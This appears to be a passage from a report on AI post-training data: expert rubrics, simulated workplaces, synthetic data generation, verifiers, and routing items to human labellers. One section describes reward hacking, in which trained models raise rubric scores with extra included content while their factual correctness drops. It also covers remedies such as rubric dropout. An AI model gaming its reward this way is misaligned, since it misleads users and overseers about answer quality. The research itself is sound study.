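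Model-written rubrics therefore seem useful for detecting when answers get worse, but of little use for identifying what a fairly good answer still lacks. However, edits aimed at the physicians' rubrics did little to raise scores on the model-written ones either. Two physicians working separately might also disagree about what a good answer still needs, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences of opinion.

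Several developers are trying to use less of experts' time. Writing a reference answer may take less effort than writing a rubric, and Gunjal's results suggest that a reference answer preserves most of the value. In *APTER* (2026), experts write a reusable framework of criteria for a profession, and a model uses it to write the rubric for each question. Tkachenko and colleagues, at Handshake, have a model draft five rubrics, keep the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones, then add and remove criteria. The resulting scores agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's scores did, and experts could still edit the drafts.

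At the investment company Vanguard, Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade only about 100 examples of rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The explanations became a four-part rubric that a model judge could apply. The rubric and an automatic check of the search results together produced usable differences between attempts in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it provides little evidence on whether 100 examples can capture financial expertise.

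### How a model can game a rubric

Suppose the model adds a paragraph to its bicarbonate answer that recommends an unnecessary and risky drug. The rubric has no criterion about that drug, so the score stays the same. If the paragraph also mentions the patient's blood values, the score goes up.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem on a large scale. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers from before and after training. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. These overall preferences came from models. Doctors might care less about length,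 but they would surely care about the errors.

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' points were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, while under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. Models wrote these rubrics, but 76% of the physicians' criteria in HealthBench are also about including something. An expert can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead someone.

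A weak judge makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, as the lenient judge did with the 780 mEq answer.

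### Remedies and their effects

The simplest remedy is a better judge, but it is expensive. In Mahmoud's experiments, a better judge cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both medicine and science, though the trained model still produced worse answers than the original model.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly ignores 30% to 50% of the rubric criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on the same trick every time. Late in training, dropout raised the scores given by a stronger judge, not used in training, by up to 3 points on the hard part of HealthBench and 7 points on ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions.

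Randomly dropping half the criteria (dropout) slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Without dropout, the largest model reached 67.5% on ResearchQA before falling to an average of 50.4% late in training. With dropout, the late average was 57.4%. Stopping training at the peak would have given a better result than either, if the developer had known when the peak came.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to estimate that moment without using stronger judges. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing it. This gap narrows as training succeeds. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

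Other proposals change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broad ones, so the model has less opportunity to earn points by satisfying small criteria one by one.

Adding more penalties may not help. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, removing all the penalty criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. A model had written those penalties, and the researchers suspect they were too generic to catch real mistakes. Experts may be most useful for writing penalties, because a doctor has seen which plausible-sounding advice harms patients. But some qualities may be impossible to list as criteria. Cowen raised this objection with Foody, citing Kant's view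 that taste cannot be reduced to rules. Foody proposed using preference labels from people with good taste in those cases.

### Practice environments

In much professional work, each action changes what the worker has to do next. Developers train models for this kind of work in an *environment*, a simulated workplace or software system with tasks and a verifier. Mercor describes three steps in building one: create a realistic world full of data, add the tools and applications a worker would use, and write the tasks and verifiers. The second step is mostly engineering. Experts are most needed for the first and third, since they know what the files in a real office look like and when a job counts as finished.

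CoreCraft, Surge's simulated company, includes customer orders and support tickets. To create a task, an expert gets access to the company's systems, writes an instruction, such as to find a customer's orders, and lists what the model must have done by the end. Mehta and colleagues describe a model that was asked for orders marked fulfilled, paid or pending but searched only for fulfilled ones. Another searched for a brand called "Vortex Labs" and gave up when it found nothing, although the database lists the brand as "VortexLabs".

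The model attempts each task many times, and the rubric's score is again the reward. Training in CoreCraft raised scores on three outside tests of tool use by 4.5 to 7.4 points. An expert can also record herself doing the task as a demonstration, but Li and colleagues warn against tidying up these records. In the Vortex Labs case, the useful lesson is the second search after the first one fails, and an editor would be tempted to cut that step.

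### Tasks that must defeat the model

Many projects accept a task only if a current model fails it, to avoid training on work the model can already do. Foody told Cowen that he most wants tests that models do badly on and that correspond to valuable work. Surge is less strict. Its experts try their tasks on a frontier model and adjust the difficulty until models succeed some of the time.

The rule becomes harder to satisfy as models improve. In October 2025, Foody expected that within two or three years the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might need a week to find a mistake in a model's answers about law, and Cowen expected it sooner. By late 2026 the best model scored 84% on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of long tasks in professional services. An expert needs an average of two drafts for each accepted task if the model fails half of them, but twenty if it fails one in twenty, and she may not be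 paid for the other nineteen.

As the model improves, flawed tasks also make up a growing share of the drafts that pass the rule, even if the experts make no more mistakes than before. This happens because the rule rejects more of the sound drafts but none of the flawed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 of every 100 drafts have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question, so the model appears to fail however well it answers. If the model fails half of the sound drafts, about 52 of the 100 pass the rule, and 6% of those are flawed. If it fails only 5% of the sound drafts, about 8 pass, and 38% of those are flawed.

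This can easily happen with the bill-splitting task. If the programmer's test requires shares of 334, 333 and 333 in that order, it will reject a correct program that gives the extra cent to the last person. The model fails, the platform accepts the task, and training then penalises correct programs for an arbitrary choice. Contributors may also learn to write such tasks on purpose, because a trick question takes less time to write than an original problem.

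Another shortcut is to write a long rubric. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of them only 36% of the time. An expert whose task is too easy can therefore make the model fail by adding requirements, without making any of them harder. This partly explains why the best model in Surge's June 2026 results fully passed only 40% of tasks. A score that gives partial credit is less affected.

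Li and colleagues argue that a task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it, and that a hard task is not necessarily useful. A better rule would therefore be for the developer to run the model on each task several times and accept tasks it solves on some attempts but not all, which also avoids rewarding a single unlucky attempt. A second expert could then solve the task without the answer key to confirm the author's answer.

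## How models generate training data in bulk and how it is filtered

Experts cannot write enough tasks and solutions to fill a training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 reasoning model on about 800,000 examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in Nature. Even at an hour each, writing that many would take 400 people a year of full-time work. Developers therefore start with a much smaller set of human-written material, have models generate more from it, and use verifiers to discard the outputs that fail.

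### From one question to thousands

A model can create new questions by varying an existing one, called a *seed*. For example, the seed could be a question for pharmacy students, such as "How much water must be added to 50 ml of a 20% solution to make a 5% solution?", with the answer 150 ml.

If a developer asks a model for similar questions thousands of times, many of the results will be near-copies. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the French company Pleias and its academic partners dealt with this when they built SYNTH, a training set that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Before the model wrote each question, they randomly chose six settings, including the question's complexity, the kind of user and the language. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

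Other developers vary the subject. Nvidia had a model list broad topics and then subtopics, and added some by hand for a total of 3,000 topics (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). The model wrote questions about each topic and then made them more specific, since its first drafts were usually very short. Meta showed its model random snippets of real code and asked it to write programming problems inspired by them (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

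Synthetic questions can be too easy. Nvidia had one model answer synthetic prompts and prompts from real users. The answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness, so Nvidia mixed in real ones. DeepSeek now takes many of its seeds from real work. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it collects coding sessions from employees and outside partners and keeps the very complex tasks and those the model handled badly.

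Each new question also needs an answer. For the dilution question, the amount of water to add is $V(c_1/c_2 - 1)$, where $V$ is the starting volume and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the starting and target concentrations. A program can change the numbers and recalculate the answer any number of times, and Pleias did this with about 3,000 mathematical templates. But if the model writes a question about mixing two different stock solutions instead, the formula no longer applies.

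The model then attempts each question several times. Meta took 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek kept only the responses it judged correct. Both companies call this *rejection sampling*.

Next, the developer removes duplicates. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists Jaccard similarity among the usual tools for finding near-copies. This measure divides the number of words or short phrases that two texts share by the number that appear in either. It would easily catch two dilution questions that differ by one number, but it would probably miss a version about diluting orange squash. Meta's method for Llama 3 could catch that version because it compared conversations by meaning. Meta ranked similar conversations by quality and difficulty,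 then kept each one only if it differed enough from those it had already kept.

The developer also has to remove questions that overlap with the tests it will use to measure the model. The software company ServiceNow did this as the last filtering step for *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025). Overlap can occur even if nobody has copied a test, because a model whose pre-training data included test questions may reproduce them when asked for new ones. Li and colleagues warn that searching for matching answers is not enough. For example, a translated test question would get past any word-by-word comparison.

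Finally, the developer trains the model on the remaining data and uses the improved model to generate the next batch. Meta ran six of these rounds for Llama 3.

### Five kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What it needs | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | a program and tests | the tests miss the bug |
| Answer matching | a known final answer | a guess or bad reasoning happens to reach it |
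| Majority vote | many attempts at the question | most attempts make the same mistake |
| Proof checking | a statement and proof in a formal language | the formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Model judge | instructions, often with a rubric or reference answer | the answer looks convincing |

Running code is a strong check only if the tests are good. For about a million synthetic coding conversations, Meta had Llama 3 write both the solution and the tests. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them using the error messages. But after a failure, the model could change either the solution or the tests, so a solution based on a misreading of the problem could still end up passing.

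DeepSeek used a better safeguard for R1, checking model-written tests against past contest submissions. It collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites and had a model write test generators for them. It discarded any tests that gave wrong results on correct submissions, then selected those that exposed faulty ones. This check works only for problems that people have already solved.

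Answer matching is simpler. DeepSeek used algebra software to compare mathematical answers, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. Answer matching is weakest on multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek used 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of earning the full reward.

Majority voting takes the most common answer from several attempts, so it needs no answer key. R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, solved 77.9% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition in single attempts and 86.7% when DeepSeek used majority voting. A developer can therefore use the majority answer to label new questions, as long as the model is usually right. In the earlier chemistry example, most attempts made the same textbook error, so a majority vote would have marked that error as correct and training would have reinforced it.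 Li and colleagues note that these labels can become less accurate as the generated questions get harder.

A proof checker such as Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it is hard to translate problems into a formal language, and few questions in law or medicine can be translated at all. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's mathematics problems because it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

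Model judges handle everything else, with mixed results. Nvidia reports that on pairs of chat responses that were hard to tell apart, a general model judge chose the better one only 54% of the time, while a reward model Nvidia had trained on human preferences did so 87% of the time. Judges can also favour whichever response comes first, so Nvidia ran its general judge twice on each pair, with the order reversed the second time, and used only the pairs on which both verdicts agreed.

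Those results are from 2024, and judges have improved since. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains the same model to answer and to judge its own answers against rubrics. It reports better performance with only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, a model that has learned a false statement is likely to accept it when judging its own answers.

### Why the same filter fails on hard questions

The quality of the filtered data depends on the verifier, but also on how often the model was right to begin with. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct before filtering, $t$ the share of correct answers that pass, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass. Of all the answers, a fraction $pt$ are correct and pass, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ are wrong and pass. The purity of the filtered data, meaning the share that is correct, is therefore

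$$\text{purity} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

In a hypothetical example, a verifier passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On moderately difficult questions, the model gets 300 of 1,000 answers right. The verifier keeps 285 of those and 70 wrong ones, so about 80% of the resulting training data is correct. On hard questions, the model gets only 20 of 1,000 answers right. The verifier keeps 19 of those and 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the training data is correct.

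Writing the formula as odds makes it clear how much better the verifier would need to be:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

This verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9.5, whatever the difficulty. To reach 80% purity on the hard questions, it would have to multiply the odds by 196, which means accepting about 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 10%. Adding a second verifier with the same error rates would raise purity from 16% to 65%, but only if the two erred independently, and two model judges may well accept the same plausible error.

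Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem either. If the model makes 30 independent attempts at a question it can never answer correctly, this verifier has a 96% chance of accepting at least one of them. A developer that keeps one accepted answer per question would add a wrong demonstration for almost every question beyond the model's ability.

The example so far optimistically assumes that the verifier is equally reliable at every level of difficulty. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade code for correctness and style, and at first kept only the examples with perfect marks. The resulting model did worse on benchmarks, mainly because the filter removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta recovered the lost performance by revising answers to some of those prompts until they passed.

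Developers can also check each hard item more thoroughly. In DeepSeek's 2026 system for coding tasks, several agents attempt a new task, and another agent reads the attempts and looks for factual errors, loopholes and tests that don't match the instructions. A repair agent fixes these problems, and the task goes back for another inspection. DeepSeek checks tasks again whenever it reuses them, since each training run provides new attempts to examine. Where automatic checks remain unreliable, a developer can send the item to a person.

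### What developers disclose about the mixture

Few developers publish the share of their data that people wrote, and those that do count it in different ways.

| Model | Model-written data | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | most of the post-training data | "small amounts"; 2.4% of multilingual fine-tuning data |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | over 98% of fine-tuning and preference data | about 20,000 items |
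| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 600,000 reasoning examples, plus others | people rewrote or checked thousands of starting examples; no overall share |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | no share | a "minimal set" of annotations for judging |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | large-scale task generation; no share | no share |

Nvidia's 98% figure understates how much the human data mattered. Half of the 20,000 human items were preference data, which Nvidia used to train its reward model. That model filtered synthetic conversations and ranked many of the synthetic preference pairs, so about 10,000 human judgments influenced a far larger dataset. Many of the prompts also came from people, including chatbot users and writers of mathematics problems.

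DeepSeek describes in more detail what people did for R1. The company started with R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without human demonstrations. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Human annotators rewrote some of this reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked all of the model's versions. Annotators also checked the reasoning DeepSeek generated for tasks such as writing.

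DeepSeek says it wanted this style mainly to make R1 more pleasant to use, and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much. So the annotators' rewriting contributed more to R1's readability than to its problem-solving ability. People also contributed to that ability by writing the exam and competition problems that R1-Zero was trained on.

The 800,000 examples also show how strongly verifiers influence what developers generate. Mathematics and code make up 75% of the examples and, because the solutions are long, about 92% of the tokens. Other science subjects make up just over 1% of the examples. These proportions don't measure what users need, and a developer that relied only on bulk generation would probably neglect most professional work.

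In 2026, DeepSeek credited "essentially all" of V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to better synthetic data and practice environments. This is plausible, since the company used only well-established training algorithms. People still contributed substantially, since many of the tasks came from employees' and partners' real work and from failures that employees reported. DeepSeek also removed low-value model-written text from the same model's pre-training data, arguing that such text mostly repeats existing information and may do harm over a long training run. Unlike most model-written web pages, a generated task comes with a way to check the answer.

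Releasing the data is more useful than publishing a percentage because outsiders can inspect it. Nvidia has released many of the datasets for its latest large model, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). They include synthetic legal texts for pre-training. In one experiment, adding these texts raised a smaller model's average score on a version of LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, from 64.6 to 74.7.

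Developers of closed models disclose much less. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems, including where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are and whether any were bought or licensed. Developers only have to say whether they used synthetic data, so a company could truthfully answer yes whether models wrote 5% of its post-training data or 98%. It doesn't have to name the model that wrote the data, or say how many experts wrote or corrected the rest. The required summaries are therefore not enough to determine how much the leading closed models depend on human data.

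### What a model can learn from a stronger one

Meta's smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model, whose output can contain solutions that a smaller model could not have produced. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did not benefit from training on its own output and sometimes got worse, because that output contained only what it could already do, along with its mistakes. Meta therefore ran the generated code and used the test results to correct it, which gave the model new information.

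ServiceNow used distillation to train a 15-billion-parameter model on answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The trained model matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528 on a combined index of ten tests. ServiceNow also tried DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the teacher in a small experiment, and the results with the two teachers were within two percentage points of each other on three tests. Once a teacher is good enough, the choice of questions and filters may matter more than the choice of teacher. Distillation also passes on the teacher's habits, and Li and colleagues warn that these can include hidden traits that nobody intended to pass on.

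A model can even outperform the model that generated its training data. Nvidia trained an early version of Nemotron-4 on data from Mixtral, an open model by the French company Mistral, and the result was better than Mixtral. This is consistent with Meta's finding, because Nemotron was already the stronger base model after pre-training, and Mixtral's examples helped it use what it had learned. The examples would not have helped with a problem that neither model could solve.

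Copying finished answers has a further weakness, since the student sees only the teacher's work in training but has to continue from its own mistakes in use. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, describes a newer method called *on-policy distillation*. The student writes the answer, and the teacher evaluates each token. In a simple version, the training signal for a token is

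$$A = \log \pi_T - \log \pi_S$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave that token. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher only 5%, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The student thus gets corrections at the points where it actually goes wrong.

Both methods need a teacher model better than the student. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, but it can train specialist models as teachers. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of them into one. The combined model learns skills the specialists already have, but each specialist still has to acquire its skill from human data, verifiers or both.

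A developer can also train a model on the output of a copy of itself that was given extra help. Lambert describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had its model review its own work with a list of common bugs and then learn from the corrections. Pleias used larger models as teachers and similarly showed them the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. The student model had to learn to answer without the passage. This worked well for facts in the chosen articles, but Pleias's models lagged well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, because generation cannot supply facts that are missing from both the teacher and the source material. It also cannot supply professional knowledge that nobody has written down.

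## How the pipeline decides which items a person should see

Experts can supply knowledge missing from both a model and its sources, but they have time for only a small share of what the model generates. *Routing* means deciding whether a model or a person handles each item, such as a pair of answers that needs a preference label or a solution that needs to be marked right or wrong.

### The routing rule

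A developer should send an item to a person when the expected loss from a model error exceeds the human cost plus the expected loss from a human error. For item $x$, let $p_m(x)$ and $p_h(x)$ be the chances that the model and the person get it wrong. If a wrong label does damage $L(x)$ and the person costs $c$, the rule is

$$p_m(x)\,L(x) > c + p_h(x)\,L(x), \quad\text{or}\quad p_m(x) > p_h(x) + \frac{c}{L(x)}$$

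Suppose a pharmacist charges $5 to check a drug dose and is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong label costs the developer $50. These numbers and those in the next example are invented. The developer should then send her any dose that the model has more than a 15% chance of getting wrong. If a wrong label costs only $20, the threshold rises to 30%. If it costs $5, the developer should send her nothing, because the check costs as much as the error.

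The rule depends on the gap between the model's error rate and the person's, so an item may not be worth sending even when the model is very uncertain about it. If a model is wrong about 40% of the time on questions of taste and people are wrong 38% of the time, a human label adds almost nothing. This is a concern for preference data, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

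Developers will usually struggle to estimate $L$, because a single wrong label changes a trained model too little to measure. It is easier to set the share of items that people will see, such as 10%, and choose the items where a person is likely to help most.

### An example with 100,000 items

Suppose a model labels 100,000 items and gets 10% of them wrong. The developer sends the 10,000 items with the lowest confidence scores to people, who label them from scratch and get 5% wrong. The number of errors left in the dataset depends on how many of the model's 10,000 errors were among the items sent to people.

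| Share of the model's errors in the routed items | Model errors left | Human errors | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (items chosen at random) | 9,000 | 500 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 500 | 8.5% |
| 60% | 4,000 | 500 | 4.5% |

If people had labelled everything, 5% of the labels would be wrong. Good routing produces a more accurate dataset with a tenth of the human work, because the model is more accurate than people on the 90,000 items it keeps. To match the all-human dataset, routing has to send people 55% of the model's errors. In the 20% case, the model is still wrong on almost 9% of the items it keeps, so sending more of them to people would improve the data.

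The example optimistically assumes that people find the routed items no harder than the rest. If they mislabeled 20% of those items, 6% of the final labels would be wrong in the 60% case.

### Signals that an item needs a person

A developer doesn't know $p_m(x)$ for a new item, so it has to estimate it from indirect signals.

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt passes the verifier | a problem beyond the model, or a faulty answer key | wrong attempts that the verifier accepts |
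| Samples or judges disagree | ambiguous items and unstable reasoning | mistakes that every sample or judge repeats |
| Low stated confidence | items the model itself rates as doubtful | wrong answers with high confidence scores |
| Verifiers conflict | a fault in one of them, such as a bad test | errors that both accept |
| Distance from earlier data | unfamiliar subjects and formats | a familiar-looking question with one crucial change |

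The pipeline can easily find items with no successful attempt wherever a verifier exists. For code, disagreement between verifiers also helps identify items a person should see. If a program passes its tests but a model judge flags it for ignoring part of the request, either the tests or the judge is wrong, and a programmer can find out which.

Sending a person only the items on which model judges disagree can miss many errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *TaP* (2025) compared preference labels on 300 items. Human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, while model judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and models was mostly near 80%. If two judges agree with each other on 90% of pairs, and each agrees with a person on 80%, then each judge differs from the person on 20% of pairs. When the judges disagree about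 which of two answers is better, exactly one of them must match the person, so these cases account for only 5 of each judge's 20 percentage points. On another 15% of pairs, both judges choose the answer that the person rejected. Routing on disagreement would therefore miss three-quarters of each judge's mismatches with the person, though the person will be wrong in some of those cases.

Disagreement is often still a better signal than stated confidence. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, tested both on six text-labelling datasets. They put each question to ChatGPT in seven forms, including multiple choice, true or false, and a leading question. They then measured the spread of answers by entropy:

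$$H = -\sum_a q_a \ln q_a$$

Here $q_a$ is the share of the seven forms that produced answer $a$. Entropy is 0 when all seven give the same answer, 0.41 for a 6–1 split and 0.68 for a 4–3 split. The items with the lowest entropy kept ChatGPT's labels, and people labeled the rest.

The researchers trained a small classifier on each mixture and scored it out of 100 on unseen examples. On a dataset of possible paraphrases, with ChatGPT labelling 80% of the items, splitting the items by entropy gave a score of 73.1, compared with 65.8 for a random split and 63.9 for a split by ChatGPT's stated confidence. ChatGPT's labels on this dataset were worse where its stated confidence was higher. On news topics, 94% of items had a confidence score of at least 0.8, so the scores barely separated good labels from bad. Asking the question seven times in the same words also gave a weak signal, because ChatGPT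 usually repeated its answer.

The amount of labeling ChatGPT could take over depended on the task. It could label about a third of the news items with no loss of quality, but giving it any of the tweets about abortion or the conversations that might turn hostile made the classifier worse.

The reliability of confidence scores still varies by task. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested Jev, a model designed to give calibrated scores, meaning that labels with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. The test covered only labels with at least 90% confidence, which were at least 85% accurate on just 6 of 14 tasks. Accuracy was 97.5% for figurative language but 61% for predicting toxic conversations. The scores ranked items usefully on most tasks, so a developer can use them if it sets a separate threshold for each task.

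An uncertain item can go to a stronger, more expensive model before it goes to a person, an approach Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They note that reward models trained on human preferences generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs, which is a reason to also use an item's distance from earlier data as a signal.

### Using uncertainty to direct human work

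In an earlier project, *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used a model's uncertainty to decide what to generate. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a model on an existing dataset, MultiNLI, and selected the quarter of examples on which its confidence in the right answer fluctuated most during training. In one such example, a 5% chance that a part has no defects implies a 95% chance that it has one. They gave GPT-3 each selected example with four similar ones, and it wrote new examples that followed the same pattern, including one about vacant and occupied seats.

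The researchers kept the half of GPT-3's examples on which the trained model's predictions had varied most. Two crowdworkers then reviewed each of the 118,724 remaining examples, which they could label, revise or discard. The final dataset had 107,885 examples, of which people had revised only 3.5%. On eight outside tests, a model trained on this dataset beat one trained on MultiNLI, which is four times larger. The gains included 11% on HANS and 9% on Adversarial NLI, two tests designed to expose shallow shortcuts.

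People still saw every example in WANLI. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to get the benefit of a fully human-labelled preference dataset with a small fraction of the human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then compare the reward model's scores with those labels. If GPT-4o preferred answer A but the reward model scores B higher, the label conflicts with the general pattern in the data and is probably wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the strongest conflicts and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.

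The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the GPT-4o labels that fit the pattern well. After several rounds, the reward model relabels the whole dataset. The researchers used the new labels to train a language model and compared it with models trained on three other sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each model's answers better than those from the same model before preference training.

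| Source of labels | HH-RLHF (assistant conversations) | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In both mixed sets, people labelled 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7% of the TL;DR pairs. The selected labels were clearly more useful than the random ones. The win over the all-human labels is less impressive because the method also drops doubtful pairs from the reward model's training data. A fairer comparison would also remove noisy pairs from the human dataset. The "human" labels came from the original datasets, so the method had to match those annotators' choices, including their mistakes.

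Besides choosing the right pairs, the pipeline needed to repeat the human labels in the training data and leave out doubtful GPT-4o labels. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds with both steps, but reached only 75.8% without them. That was almost the same as with no human labels, probably because the GPT-4o labels heavily outnumbered the human ones.

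Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, use each human label to guide many model labels. When their reward model's prediction differs from the human label, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs that nobody has verified. When the prediction is correct but has low confidence, the system retrieves fewer, such as three if the correct answer has a 70% probability. Several language models then label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as a guide.

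Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. A second stage added tens of millions more with no human labelling. It kept a pair without relabelling it if the reward model's confidence was high enough, which is efficient but means that no one checks the pairs on which the model is confident and wrong. The largest of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

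### Confident errors

Any system that sends only uncertain items to people will leave confident errors in the data, such as an outdated drug dose that the model gives in every sample with a high confidence score. (Factual claims therefore also need checks against outside sources.)

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model is always wrong but confident on one group of items, and always right but unsure on another. A fixed confidence threshold could then send the whole second group to experts, who would find nothing to correct, while every error stayed in the data. To address this, the researchers have experts label a small sample and use those labels to adjust the confidence scores separately for each group. When GPT-4o judged the political bias of news articles, adjusting its scores according to the political leaning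 of each article's source raised the share of articles that needed no expert from about 14% to 17%.

Their main method, which works with or without this adjustment, sets the confidence threshold using a small random sample labeled by experts. The developer first decides how many errors it can accept, such as 5% of the dataset. The sample shows how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence. The method then calculates a cautious upper estimate of the errors that would remain in the data at each possible threshold. These estimates determine how many items are left to the model.

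The researchers compared this method with a fixed rule that accepted GPT-4o's label whenever the model's stated uncertainty was below 10%. On news headlines about global warming, the fixed rule saved 63% of the expert labels but left 10.1% of the dataset wrong. The new method saved 28% and kept the error rate below 4.6% in 95% of runs. On a misinformation dataset, the fixed rule saved 50% and left 7.1% wrong, while the new method saved 18% and stayed within the error limit.

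For judging the political bias of news articles, using GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Using both, with a router that learned which model to trust on each article and how much, saved 42%.

### Random audits

A developer can check an existing routing system by sending people a random sample of the items it would normally leave to the model. In the 100,000-item example, the model keeps 90,000 items and gets 4.4% of them wrong if routing caught 60% of the errors, or 8.9% if routing caught 20%. An accurate audit of 500 items would usually estimate the error rate to within about 2 or 3 percentage points, just enough to tell the two cases apart.

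Auditors have to be more accurate than the routine labellers. Suppose each item has two possible labels, the model mislabels 4.4% of items, and auditors mislabel 5%. The auditors will disagree with the model on about 9% of items, and more than half of those disagreements will be the auditors' mistakes. A second expert should review each disagreement before anyone counts it as a model error.

A random audit can also miss rare problems. If one kind of question makes up 0.2% of the items and the model always gets it wrong, a sample of 500 items has a 37% chance of containing none of those questions. A developer can sample more items from rare or dangerous categories, as long as it gives each of them less weight when estimating the overall error rate. When an audit does find a confident error, a search for similar items, like the one in Skywork's pipeline, can find other errors that the confidence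 scores missed.

### Correcting an estimate with prediction-powered inference

Audit labels can also correct conclusions that a developer draws from a much larger number of model labels. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 100,000 generated answers an expert would accept. Experts check a random 1,000, and a model judge checks all of them. The estimate is

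$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

where $\bar{Y}_n$ is the share of the sample that experts accept, $\bar{f}_n$ is the share of the same sample that the judge accepts, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the share of the remaining answers that the judge accepts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's verdicts count.

In an invented example, experts accept 72% of the sample. The judge, which is more lenient, accepts 79% of it and 80% of the remaining 99,000 answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 72 + (80 − 79) = 73%. The judge's leniency cancels out because it affects both of the judge's figures. The remaining one-point difference suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse answers than the full set. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, no matter how biased the judge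 is.

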